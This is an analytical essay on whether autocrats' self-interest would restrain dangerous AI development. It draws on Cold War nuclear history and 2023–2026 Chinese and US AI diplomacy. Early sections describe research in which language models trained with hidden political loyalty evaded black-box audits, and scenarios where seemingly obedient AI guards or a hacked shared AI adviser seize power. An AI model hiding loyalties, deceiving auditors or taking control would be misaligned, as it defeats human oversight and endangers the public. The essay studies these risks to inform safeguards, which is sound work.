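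Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, created a limited form of hidden loyalty by training language models of three sizes to favour a particular politician in certain conversations and behave normally in others. They tested whether auditors could discover the loyalty by questioning the models and prompting them in other ways. The standard techniques found nothing unless the auditors knew which politician to look for, and even then the best technique worked in only 17 percent of attempts. Examining the training data was more effective.

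The models were small and their loyalty was narrow, so the experiment does not show that anyone could build an AI that plots on a politician's behalf. But it does suggest that a ruler who buys AI and can test it only from the outside should not put much trust in tests that find nothing wrong.

An AI can also favour its owner without anyone intending it. According to *a research agenda for secret loyalties*, users found in July 2025 that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it had not meant the model to do this.

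### Trusting the AI when nobody else can be trusted

Davidson describes a president who gives an AI control of a robot army because he thinks it is loyal to him. If the AI is secretly misaligned, his coup may succeed, but he will have made an AI takeover easier. Forethought similarly expects that such a coup could work until the AI seized power for itself. The danger comes from an AI that seems obedient, since the president would be unwise to give the army to one he knew was misaligned.

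A plotter will struggle to discover the mistake. A government that deploys AI openly can ask engineers, officers and outside experts to watch for suspicious behaviour. Someone trying to seize power cannot ask most of these people, because they would oppose the attempt. She has to give the AI a great deal of power while hiding what it does from those who might notice a fault, which makes a takeover by the AI easier than in a normal deployment.

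An established autocrat has less need for secrecy, since she already controls the state and can order engineers to inspect her systems. But the engineers who understand the systems well enough to find a hidden loyalty could also insert one. The more she distrusts them, the more she will be tempted to have one AI inspect another, or to skip the inspection.

The AXRP interviewer, Daniel Filan, hoped this danger would deter company heads from attempting a coup. Someone who had taught an AI to hide its loyalty to him would have to wonder whether it was also hiding goals of its own. Even if he were 95 percent sure it was not, he would be exposing a comfortable life to a one in 20 chance of disaster.

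Davidson was not convinced, because he expects hidden loyalties to become possible before AI systems can hide their own goals. A large research effort can teach an AI to pass tests it could not work out how to pass by itself, and a company might also keep its best tests secret from the AI. But he accepted that a plotter would probably have to push AI into the army faster than competitors did, and that anyone who feared misalignment would hesitate to do this.

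A 5 percent risk would not deter many people for long. By the threshold formula for a selfish gamble, someone with a safe alternative should accept it if success would make his life and position more than about 5 percent more valuable. A ruler who fears her generals would accept much more. Suppose she has a 40 percent chance of being overthrown if people guard her. AI guards would reduce this to 5 percent, but there is a 15 percent chance that they would seize power themselves. Her total risk with AI guards is

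1 − 0.95 × 0.85 = 19 percent

The ruler has halved the danger to herself and exposed everyone else to a 15 percent chance of an AI takeover. She can make this choice even if she believes all her scientists' warnings.

### Capturing one ruler or many institutions

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that algorithms could take over an authoritarian regime far more easily than a democracy. He says this could happen without anything like a robot rebellion if the people at the top trusted the algorithm enough. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he says that an AI might need to manipulate only one person in a dictatorship, whereas an AI that learned to manipulate the US president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media and large companies.

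Suppose an AI has a 30 percent chance of manipulating any one person or institution. It would have a 30 percent chance of capturing a state run by a dictator, but less than a 3 percent chance of capturing a state where three independent institutions had to agree.

The advantage of divided power shrinks if all three rely on the same AI. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most of the armed forces take advice from one system because it is better than its competitors. A few officers hack into it and have it tell everyone at once that a coup has already succeeded. *Algorithmic A-Legality* is more pessimistic, arguing that democracies do little to restrain private economic power now and so cannot expect to control autonomous AI that companies have built into the work of government.

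Harari's claim is based on how states are organised, and there is no historical case to test it. It is plausible as long as a democracy's institutions use different AI systems and can overrule one another. But he also says that taking over a dictatorship depends on the dictator's trust, which many dictators are slow to give. A suspicious ruler who keeps several advisers and fully believes none of them would be harder to manipulate than one who relies on a single AI because she distrusts all her people.

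### Checks that a frightened ruler would buy

A ruler who understands these dangers has a strong private reason to pay for checks on her AI. Suppose better testing could reduce the chance that the AI guards seize power from 15 percent, as in the earlier example, to 5 percent. Her total risk would fall by 9.5 percentage points, from about 19 percent to about 10 percent. If she had $100 billion at stake, the testing would be worth $9.5 billion to her, and it would also make the public safer. She might care about this risk more than the general danger from AI because her own guards threaten her directly.

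But better testing can also persuade her to use AI guards in the first place, just as making a dangerous project safer can tempt a ruler to start it. She would keep her human guards if AI guards had a 40 percent chance of seizing power, but switch to AI guards if testing reduced that chance to 15 percent.

Davidson thinks most measures against AI-enabled coups also reduce the risk from misaligned AI. But a ruler wants to prevent coups against herself without limiting her own power, so her interests overlap with the public's less than Davidson's view implies. The table compares measures Forethought recommends with two that an autocrat might prefer.

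| Measure | Whom it protects her from | What it does for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for hidden loyalties and hidden goals | Suppliers, officials, foreign spies, misaligned AI | Lowers the risk of AI takeover |
| Tight security around AI training | Insiders and hackers who might tamper with it | Lowers the risk of AI takeover |
| Monitoring of large data centres | People running secret AI projects | Lowers the risk of AI takeover |
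| AI that refuses illegal orders from anyone | Officials plotting a coup | Protects people from her as well, so she may reject it |
| Weapons that obey only her | Generals and soldiers | Removes people who could refuse orders or notice faults |
| AI surveillance of possible plotters | Generals and rivals | Makes people more afraid to report problems |

The first three measures help everyone, but they can also make a dictatorship more secure. When a test finds no loyalty to a foreign state or a company head, the ruler is also assured that her AI systems will obey her against her own people. Davidson points out that if alignment works, a president who seizes power could keep it indefinitely instead of losing it to the AI.

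Using several suppliers creates a less obvious conflict. Davidson suggests that one company's AI could control a military robot while another company's AI could shut it down. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* advises governments to buy from several companies and get their testing tools from an independent source.

Suppose one AI controls a ruler's robots and a second can switch them off, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of being disloyal. A disloyal AI could turn the robots on people only if both were disloyal, which has a 1 percent chance, compared with 10 percent for a single system. But either AI could leave the ruler undefended, the first by refusing to fight and the second by switching the robots off. The chance that at least one is disloyal is 19 percent. The public is much safer with two systems, while a ruler who expects a rebellion may prefer one. If both systems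 came from the same underlying model, they might share the same fault, and the second would add little protection.

The number of AI projects raises a similar problem, which Davidson considers the main point on which preventing coups may conflict with preventing an AI takeover. A single national project might allow a country to develop AI more slowly, but nobody outside it would have AI good enough to check its work. An autocrat might prefer a single project because it is easier to watch, but its director would become the person most able to depose her.

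A ruler could instead buy AI from abroad. Davidson suggests that companies could refuse to sell their most powerful systems to autocracies, or sell versions that will not help anyone seize power. He expects this only to delay the danger, because China could eventually develop such systems and sell them. A ruler who bought a restricted foreign system would struggle to tell a safety limit from a hidden loyalty to the seller. Her fear of foreign control would give her a reason to build her own AI, perhaps with less experienced researchers and weaker safeguards.

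Forethought argues that even powerful leaders should support limits on everyone, including themselves, because nobody knows in advance who will be in a position to seize power. This argument is most persuasive to people who are unsure of their own chances. An autocrat who already commands the army and the country's data centres can see that she is the most likely to win, and she would lose more from shared control than she would gain. A ruling party's leaders do not know which of them will be in charge when AI can help someone seize power, so they have more reason to agree that no single person should command it.

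## War and nuclear weapons as the closest tests

Nobody has yet seen how an autocrat behaves when she believes AI could kill her, but rulers have long shared other dangers with the public. A ruler who loses a war can lose her office and sometimes her life, and a nuclear war would probably have killed many of the leaders able to start one. If personal danger makes small-coalition rulers careful, they should have worked harder to prevent these disasters than to prevent floods.

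### Does defeat cost autocrats their office?

Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (1999) apply selectorate theory to war in *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace*. They argue that leaders with large coalitions put more effort into winning because, if a policy fails, they cannot satisfy millions of supporters with gifts. A ruler with few supporters can please them more cheaply by giving them gifts than by strengthening the army.

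A small-coalition ruler can also survive defeat more easily, as long as she has money left for gifts to her supporters. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that defeat is more likely to cost democratic leaders their office, and that these leaders therefore start only wars they expect to win. The work is mainly a formal model, supported by its fit with eight patterns in the history of war that researchers already knew about, which is a weaker test than predicting new ones.

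Debs and Goemans found almost the opposite. They also started from a model, in which two leaders bargain over a dispute and fight if they cannot agree. They then estimated how the outcome of a war affected a leader's risk of losing office. Defeat significantly raised the risk for non-democratic leaders but had no significant effect for democratic ones.

Both claims can be true, because one is about how often defeated leaders lose office and the other is about how much defeat raises that risk. Suppose a democratic leader has a 30 percent chance of losing office after a victory and a 45 percent chance after a defeat, while an autocrat's chances are 10 percent and 35 percent. The defeated democrat is more likely to fall, but defeat adds 25 percentage points to the autocrat's risk and only 15 to the democrat's. A selfish leader deciding how hard to fight should consider this added risk and how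 much she would lose if she fell. If losing office would take away 60 percent of everything the autocrat values and 20 percent of everything the democrat values, defeat adds an expected loss of 15 percent for the autocrat and 3 percent for the democrat.

The finding about democratic leaders is weaker than it looks. If they start only wars they expect to win, they suffer few defeats, and a real effect is hard to detect in so few cases. Voters may also forgive a leader who loses a war that someone else started. The non-democratic group is very mixed, since Weeks found that leaders who answer to a civilian elite often lose power after a defeat, while personalist rulers are more likely to keep it.

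If defeat is so dangerous for autocrats, it would still be odd for them to fight less hard. The guardianship dilemma is one possible explanation, since a ruler who fears her own generals more than the enemy may keep the army weak.

If Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right, an autocrat can be careless even about losing a war, as long as she can pay her supporters afterward. The argument that the risk of an AI catastrophe would make her more careful could still hold, because she could not pay them after extinction or an AI takeover.

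If Debs and Goemans are right, autocrats respond to threats to themselves, though not always in a way that helps the public. In their model, a leader will concede less to keep the peace if her hold on office depends heavily on the outcome and she expects a bad fate after losing office. Suppose a ruler could avoid a war by giving up a border province, but would then face a 40 percent chance of overthrow. If she fought, she would have an even chance of winning, and her risk of overthrow would be 10 percent after a victory and 60 percent after a defeat. That averages 35 percent, so she fights. A leader whose risk was 20 percent whatever happened would give up the province to avoid the damage a war would do.

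James Fearon's *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies* (2013) shows why a large personal stake can make a ruler either more or less cautious about war. He compares autocrats with citizens of democracies that exploit the people they conquer. An autocrat gains more from conquest because she shares the spoils with fewer people. She also loses more from defeat because she can lose office completely, while the citizens might only pay higher taxes. Which effect is stronger depends on the costs of war and on how much people dislike risk. An autocrat choosing whether to build dangerous AI has the same two reasons to behave differently from the public.

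### Brezhnev and the button

Nuclear war is a closer comparison than conventional war, because even the winner might lose everything. Much of what is known about how Soviet leaders reacted to this danger comes from General Andrian Danilevich, who served on the Soviet General Staff from 1964 to 1990. As the Cold War ended, Hines, Mishulovich and Shull interviewed him several times for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the US Defense Department.

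Danilevich described a 1972 exercise in which officers presented computer models of an American first strike to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and Alexei Kosygin, the prime minister. In the models, the strike reduced the armed forces to a thousandth of their strength, killed 80 million citizens, destroyed 85 percent of industry and raised radiation in the European part of the country to lethal levels. He said both men were "visibly terrified".

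Brezhnev then had to press a button that would launch missiles with dummy warheads. He turned pale, his hand trembled, and he asked the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, several times to assure him that it was only an exercise.

Danilevich was standing next to Grechko, but he told this story 20 years later. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, note that the passage of time and selective memory can distort such interviews. It is also unclear what Brezhnev was afraid of. The briefing was about the deaths of 80 million people, and he asked what pressing the button would do. Horror at killing millions would explain the scene just as well as fear for himself would.

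According to Danilevich, Brezhnev so disliked thinking about military questions that, despite his fear, he left them to his defence ministers and let them decide what forces they needed. The General Staff suppressed the results of the 1972 study because it thought them too damaging to morale. In later studies, it adjusted the models to predict less destruction, for example by assuming that some warheads would miss their targets or fail to explode. Danilevich said this made the leadership somewhat more willing to fight a nuclear war, an attitude that lasted until the early or mid-1980s.

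The Soviet Union also kept building weapons. A serious build-up began in 1975 and 1976, and Danilevich said that nobody who decided on it considered the consequences of using the weapons. Burr and Savranskaya report that, as Brezhnev's health failed, many decisions passed to the missile industry. It delivered more weapons than the armed services asked for, and its officials objected to cuts because these would cause unemployment. In selectorate theory's terms, missile contracts were partly private goods for people whose support the leadership needed. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely persuaded that the industry had that much influence.

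Brezhnev's reaction suggests that a ruler may be very reluctant to order a catastrophe but still allow his country to build the means to cause one. With AI, this reluctance might come too late, because building the system could itself cause the catastrophe.

### When fear is a reason to strike first

A ruler who fears for her life may even start a nuclear war if she expects her enemy to start one. Let q be the chance that the enemy is about to attack, a her chance of surviving in power if she strikes first, and b her chance if the enemy does. If she waits and no attack comes, she keeps everything. She should strike first if

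q > (1 − a)/(1 − b)

Suppose a ruler has a 5 percent chance of surviving an enemy attack. If striking first would raise this to 60 percent, she should do it whenever she thinks an attack is more than 42 percent likely. If it would raise her chance only to 20 percent, she should wait unless she is at least 84 percent sure an attack is coming. If striking first would not improve her chance at all, she should never do it.

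Some Soviet military leaders wanted to be able to strike first if they detected preparations for an American attack. Burr and Savranskaya report that Kosygin strongly opposed this and forbade people even to discuss it, but that it remained an option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. American war plans included a similar option. Each side feared the other's plans and took them as a reason to keep its own.

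The value of striking first fell as the arsenals grew. Danilevich said that by the 1980s a first strike might destroy up to 80 percent of the enemy's weapons, but the rest could still destroy the Soviet state. In the formula, a had fallen close to b. Fear for one's life became a good reason for restraint only because neither side could protect itself by attacking.

Even then, fear could be dangerous in a crisis. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018), a research institute at George Washington University, show how anxious some Soviet officials were after a NATO exercise in November 1983. A Soviet military journal discussed how hard it was to tell an exercise from a real attack, and the head of the KGB wrote in 1984 that his agency's most important task was to detect the threat of a nuclear strike. In 1989, American intelligence analysts still could not rule out a pre-emptive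 Soviet attack during a crisis. But Danilevich denied there had been a war scare in the General Staff. He thought the KGB had exaggerated the danger because it did not understand military affairs.

An autocrat who believes a rival's AI is about to destroy her has a similar reason to act first, by attacking the rival's data centres or finishing her own system sooner. Whether her fear protects the public depends on whether acting first would make her safer.

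### Threatening the leaders themselves

When American officials planned how to deter Soviet leaders, they considered what those leaders feared most. In July 1980, President Jimmy Carter signed Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59), which gave him more options for fighting a nuclear war short of an all-out attack. The National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012) explains that the United States would first respond to a nuclear attack by striking mainly military forces and the centres that controlled them. Planners also had to prepare attacks on the Soviet system of political control, but the president could hold these back until later. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Carter War Plan Released* (2012) describes the aim as threatening the Soviet Union's ability to wage nuclear war and "maintain its power".

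This was less of a change than newspapers suggested in 1980, because American plans had included political and military leaders as targets since at least 1974. The policy continued under President Ronald Reagan. History News Network's *Reagan's Nuclear War Briefing Declassified* reports that papers for his 1982 briefing named the Kremlin leadership as one of the main targets of retaliation.

US officials disagreed about whether Soviet leaders cared most about themselves. In April 1979, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and the secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, agreed that Soviet leaders were deterred mainly by the threat to their population. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, disagreed, which the National Security Archive suggests was because he tended to emphasise military and leadership targets. If Brezhnev was purely selfish, he would have cared about the population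 only because he needed it to produce, fight and obey. Brzezinski and Vance, who were among the officials with the most reason to understand him, thought otherwise, or at least considered the distinction unimportant.

Killing the leaders could also have made the war worse. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* (1979) record that David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, asked at the White House on 26 April 1979 whether it would be wise to destroy the Soviet leaders' ability to hold back their forces. He pointed out that the remaining missiles might launch automatically if the leaders disappeared. After PD-59 leaked, Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists similarly asked who would be left to end the war.

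Fear of such an attack gave Soviet leaders a reason to consider the automatic launch that Aaron worried about. The Soviet Union explored a system, often called Dead Hand, that could launch missiles after sensors detected the light, shock or radiation of nuclear explosions. Danilevich said the military considered it too dangerous and stopped work on it, but several other former officials said the Soviet Union had deployed it for use in crises. Leaders who feared an attack on themselves might have given up some control over whether a war destroyed the world. A ruler who lets AI control her weapons because she fears a sudden attack would take a similar risk.

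The best evidence that threatening Soviet leaders made them more willing to compromise comes from the Pershing II missiles that the United States began deploying in West Germany in 1983. According to the Danilevich interview in The Black Vault's *The Crowded Path to Unlimited Soviet Arsenals*, these missiles could reach vital parts of the Soviet Union in about six minutes, while Soviet missiles needed more than half an hour to reach the United States. The General Staff saw the Pershings as a great threat to political and administrative centres. Danilevich said the Soviet side was already compromising when only about a third of them had been deployed, and it eventually accepted the removal of medium-range missiles on terms he considered unfavourable.

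This fits the idea that leaders respond to a danger they cannot escape, since six minutes is very little time to reach a bunker. But the missiles also threatened the state's ability to retaliate, and any Soviet government would have wanted to protect that, even if its leaders did not care about their own safety.

### Shelters and nuclear winter

Soviet leaders had prepared many places to hide. At the meeting on 26 April 1979, Brown said that the United States had targeted their usual locations and known bunkers, but could not be sure it knew about all the others. American intelligence kept finding more, most of which had existed for some time. Brown thought the American leadership was much more vulnerable than the Soviet leadership. Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, doubted that the difference was so large and expected both leaderships to be fragile.

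A briefing the day before had alarmed the Americans. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* (1979) reports a study in which a Soviet attack quickly destroyed almost all the main American command centres, including the White House, and the helicopter meant to evacuate the president. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff worried that officials would not appreciate the importance of a better helicopter and of basing the president's command aircraft further inland.

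This is roughly what the theory predicts, since private protection is attractive to a ruler who needs few supporters, but it is not strong evidence. American leaders relied more on aircraft than on bunkers, and missiles from Soviet submarines could reach Washington very quickly. The Soviet bunkers also helped to deter an attack, because leaders who survived could order retaliation, and in that respect they protected the Soviet public too.

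There is little sign that shelters made Soviet leaders reckless, although a reliable shelter can make a ruler less willing to make sacrifices to prevent war. A leader who survived in a bunker would still have lost most of what made his office worth having, with most of his industry destroyed, his army almost gone and much of the country contaminated.

Nuclear winter would have made a shelter even less useful. In theory, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight, cool the Earth and cause harvests to fail. A leader could store food for himself but not for the population he ruled. The smoke would also spread around the world, so it would harm the country that attacked even if nobody retaliated. An AI catastrophe can likewise harm the ruler who causes it without any enemy striking back, so in this respect it resembles nuclear winter more than ordinary nuclear war.

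In the late 1960s or early 1970s, Soviet analysts began studying how nuclear war would affect the climate. According to one of them, Vitalii Tsygichko, they discussed these effects years before American scientists published work on them in the 1980s. But Hines and colleagues conclude that the Soviet work did not influence decisions until the early 1980s. The leadership thus took about ten years to act on its own experts' knowledge of a danger that would reach everyone.

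Danilevich said that the military eventually saw the ecological damage as "the death of civilization and the death of the Soviet Union". This view affected strategy and then policy, including arms control concessions that the generals strongly opposed. He attributed the change mainly to the growth of the arsenals, not to Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985.

Gorbachev himself gave the science more credit. In a 2000 interview with the journalist Mark Hertsgaard, he said that Russian and American models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. He presented the response as a matter of honour and morality. A retired statesman would be expected to say that, but his actions are consistent with it. A leader who cared only about his own life could have stopped at avoiding war. Gorbachev also proposed abolishing nuclear weapons, although the General Staff did not believe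 this would happen.

### Mao and Castro

Mao Zedong seemed to care much less about nuclear war. In November 1957, he told a meeting of Communist leaders in Moscow that such a war might kill a third or even half of the world's 2.7 billion people. He said the other half would survive, imperialism would be gone, the whole world would become socialist and the population would recover in time.

Taken literally, these remarks suggest that Mao put his cause above hundreds of millions of lives. They are weak evidence of how he valued his own life, since he did not say whether he expected to survive. They were also useful to him, because China had no nuclear weapons in 1957 and an enemy gains less by threatening a country whose leader seems unafraid. Mao later behaved more cautiously. When China tested its first bomb in 1964, it promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. In October 1969,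 when China's leaders feared a Soviet attack, he left Beijing for Wuhan.

Fidel Castro went further than Mao by asking another country to use its nuclear weapons. On 26 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, he expected an American attack on Cuba within days. In *Telegram from Fidel Castro to N. S. Khrushchev*, Castro (1962) wrote that if the Americans invaded to occupy the island, the Soviet Union must never let them strike it first with nuclear weapons. In a translation published by the JFK Library, he calls an invasion "the moment to eliminate this danger forever", however terrible the solution.

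Castro seems to be the clearest case of a ruler whom fear for his life did not restrain, but his case fits the argument about gambling for resurrection. He recommended a nuclear strike only if the United States invaded. An invasion would have ended his rule and probably his life, so he would then have had little more to lose from a nuclear war. Suppose he thought he had a 10 percent chance of surviving an invasion in power and a 5 percent chance of surviving a nuclear war. The war would have lowered his chances by only five percentage points, whereas an American or Soviet leader would have lost nearly everything. He also described the strike as legitimate self-defence against imperialism, so devotion to his cause may have mattered more than any such calculation.

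Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had much more to lose, but he also had a way out. On 28 October, he told Castro that the agreement with President Kennedy would protect Cuba "from invasion and war" (Khrushchev, 1962, *Letter from Khrushchev to Fidel Castro*). His colleagues removed him two years later, partly because of his conduct in the crisis, but they let him live in retirement. A ruler who expected his colleagues to shoot him might have found it harder to back down. Khrushchev was not reliably cautious, however. Danilevich, who was serving with Soviet forces in Poland during the crisis, thought Khrushchev might well have used nuclear weapons.

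Danilevich said that in the early 1980s Castro again pressed Moscow for a tougher policy, including possible nuclear strikes on the United States. His position changed considerably after the General Staff explained the ecological effects a Soviet strike would have on Cuba.

This case comes closest to the argument about AI. A dictator learned that a project he favoured would ruin his own country even if the enemy did nothing, and he stopped asking for it. But Danilevich is the only source for the story. The briefing concerned Cuba, so Castro may have been moved as much by concern for his people as by concern for himself. He was also secure at the time, and the same briefing might have made no difference in 1962, when he expected to lose everything.

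### Personal fear or an enemy's threat

Leaders on both sides of the Cold War avoided nuclear war for more than 40 years, whether they needed millions of supporters or a few hundred. The argument predicts this for a danger that would destroy the ruler herself, but so does deterrence, since each side had threatened to destroy the other in retaliation.

Deterrence works partly through personal fear, so the two overlap as explanations for nuclear restraint. Their predictions differ when the enemy cannot retaliate. Japan, the only country to suffer nuclear attacks in war, had no nuclear weapons in 1945. This suggests that the enemy's ability to respond matters a great deal, although the United States also refrained from attacking the Soviet Union before the Soviets had a bomb. A democracy carried out the attacks on Japan, but an autocrat in the same position would have had no more reason to fear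 for herself.

The Soviet interviews support the same conclusion. Danilevich usually explained restraint by the certainty of retaliation and the destruction of the state. Personal fear is clearest in the descriptions of Brezhnev, but even there it is hard to separate from horror at what he might do. The work on nuclear winter and models of war in Europe give the clearest signs that Soviet leaders feared their own weapons. According to Burr and Savranskaya, these models predicted that strikes on NATO airfields would contaminate Eastern Europe and parts of the Soviet Union. Such findings probably strengthened the restraint that already existed because of the enemy's missiles.

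An AI catastrophe involves no enemy who has to retaliate against a ruler for losing control of her own AI, or who can make the danger more believable by promising to punish her. A treaty backed by military force, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, would supply such a threat. The nuclear record is better evidence that this threat could restrain autocrats than that fear of AI alone would.

### How AI danger differs

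Leaders could look at photographs of Hiroshima, watch nuclear tests and calculate how many people a given number of warheads would kill. Danilevich said that with nuclear weapons "you can say exactly what damage there will be", though he added that events in a real war might not follow the plan. Researchers cannot yet calculate the damage from an AI that nobody has built, and they disagree about whether it would be dangerous. The General Staff was able to soften estimates even for a nuclear attack, and officials who want to build AI will find it much easier to dispute estimates of AI risk.

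Starting a nuclear war also required somebody to give an order, and Danilevich thought that in the end "you might not find the man who will press that button". An AI project may have no such order. Thousands of engineers might each make a system slightly more capable, and its last safe version might look almost the same as its first dangerous one. A ruler with the reluctance that made Brezhnev's hand tremble would then have no single decision to hesitate over.

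Nuclear war also differs from AI in its odds and rewards. For most leaders, an all-out nuclear war would have brought almost certain ruin and no worthwhile gain, so restraint was an easy choice. Their restraint is weak evidence about whether they would refuse a profitable project with a 5 percent chance of killing them.

The risk of an accidental nuclear war is a better guide, because leaders accepted it in return for something they wanted. Keeping missiles ready to launch helped deter the enemy, but it left little time to discover a false alarm. Danilevich recalled many times when warning systems gave signals that could have been interpreted as an attack. The Soviet Union still based its planning on launching its missiles while an attack was under way. PD-59 also included an option to launch American missiles on warning, although two of the officials who drafted it called this "operationally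 a very dangerous thing".

Nobody knows how likely an accidental war was. If the risk was 1 percent a year, a leader who stayed in office for ten years faced about a 10 percent chance of one. Over 40 years, the chance would have been about one in three. Leaders in Moscow and Washington took precautions against accidents, but they accepted a continuing danger to their own lives because they thought their rivals left them no safer choice.

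## What rulers have said and done about AI

In July 2023, soon after a trip to China, Elon Musk told two members of the US Congress that he had discussed AI safety at length with senior leaders there. He said he had raised the possibility that a superintelligence could supplant the Chinese Communist Party, and he thought this had resonated with them, according to NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China*. "No government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence," he said.

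Max Tegmark later told CNBC a more dramatic version of the story, in an interview reproduced in Newsio's *China's AI balancing act* (2024). He said Musk met Chinese officials in early 2023 and told them that if anyone built artificial general intelligence, the superintelligence would control China instead of the Party. Tegmark said some of the officials "really hadn't thought about that" and reacted strongly, and that China issued its first AI regulations less than a month later. He concludes that the Chinese government would have a reason not to build such a system even if the United States did not exist.

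Musk's warning was about the Party's hold on power, not about anyone's life. Selectorate theory treats losing office as a total loss, so it implies that the warning should have frightened the officials as much as a threat of extinction.

### Whether the warning led to regulation

The dates do not support Tegmark's suggestion that Musk's warning prompted the rules. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, according to the timeline in *Artificial Intelligence* by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. Musk did not meet the foreign minister, Qin Gang, in Beijing until 30 May, and MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk's quiet, untweeted China trip* (2023) reports that he flew home on 1 June. The final rules followed in July. The draft also built on earlier Chinese rules about synthetic content.

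Musk's first public comments on the trip also suggest that the officials were already planning to regulate AI before they met him. The Korea Times (2023) reported in June that they had told him about these plans. Tegmark may have had an earlier meeting in mind, but Musk linked the conversation to his recent trip.

The warning could still have made individual officials more worried. However, the only known account of their reaction comes from Musk, who admits to "some vested interest in China", where his company Tesla has a large factory. It is also unclear who heard the warning. MIT Technology Review cites a Reuters report that Musk met Ding Xuexiang, the Party's sixth-ranking official, but neither side announced the meeting.

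Two people doubted that such a warning would change much, even if Chinese leaders believed it. Mike Gallagher, who then chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party and took part in the discussion with Musk, feared that the warning would not slow China's AI efforts and that Xi Jinping would use AI to cement "totalitarian control". Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told CNBC that similar predictions about the internet had all proved false. She expected China to try to dominate artificial general intelligence while limiting what it could do inside the country.

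The Chinese Communist Party's experience with the internet may not apply to superintelligence. The Party could censor the internet because the danger came from what people did with it, and people fear punishment. A misaligned superintelligence would be dangerous even if every citizen obeyed. But their success with the internet may still lead Chinese leaders to think they can control superintelligence too, which would make them less afraid of it than Tegmark expects.

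### Danger to humanity or danger to the Party

Xi urged his audience at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and to keep AI "always under human control" (Xi, 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*). He compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". He spent much more of the speech on growth, open-source technology and help for poorer countries than on loss of control.

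The speech does not mention any danger to the Party or its leaders. Xi called AI a tool for humanity and spoke of human control, but did not say which humans would have it. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), keeps the passage on human control but omits the sentence about forestalling loss of control, so that sentence was probably not the main message Chinese diplomats wanted foreign governments to take away.

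*Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, went further in November. In an essay on global AI governance, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan also wrote that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differed from what people expected and even threaten human survival. In the LessWrong forum post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) cites the China specialist Matt Sheehan's view that no outlet of such authority had used stronger language about existential risk. jacquesthibs adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy.

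The warning about survival is one sentence in a long essay. Qing Yuan also discusses deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, autonomous weapons and how little AI development happens in poor countries. The essay criticises unnamed countries for export controls and asks governments to leave industry room to experiment. It recommends that countries build trust by cooperating first on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, whereas someone who feared for her life might want to begin with loss of control.

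Xi and Donald Trump discussed AI twice that autumn. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The visit nevertheless led both governments to announce a channel for handling incidents involving AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

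Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It mentions no remark by Trump about AI. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

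The next day, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", as jacquesthibs reports. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that both leaders wanted a human involved before any major military operation. Xinhua mentions neither guardrails nor military AI, so the Chinese account confirms that Xi raised the danger, but not that he accepted a particular limit.

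A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions suits a ruler who fears for her position, because soldiers who answer to her keep control of the weapons. It also suits anyone who fears an accidental war. In 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden reached a narrower understanding that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Leaders give up little by making such promises, because the promises do not limit how capable AI becomes and neither side can easily inspect the other's command systems.

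None of these official texts names the Party or its leaders as potential victims of AI. An article by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, comes closest. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports his warning in September that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. He was describing a threat to the state from a foreign rival's AI, not from China's own.

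This silence is weak evidence about what Chinese leaders believe. A party that expects to rule indefinitely has good reason not to discuss publicly how software might replace it. If leaders who feared this had a 5 percent chance of admitting it publicly, and leaders who did not fear it had a 1 percent chance of raising the subject, the silence should lower an observer's estimate of the probability that they fear it from 50 percent to 49 percent.

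### What Chinese rules cover

Since 2022, Chinese technology companies have had to tell the government how some of their algorithms work. Under the generative AI rules of July 2023, they must also submit public chatbots and the models behind them for review, which MERICS describes as de facto licensing. The regulator approved Baidu's ERNIE Bot and ten other models in August. It had focused on controlling online content when it drafted the rules.

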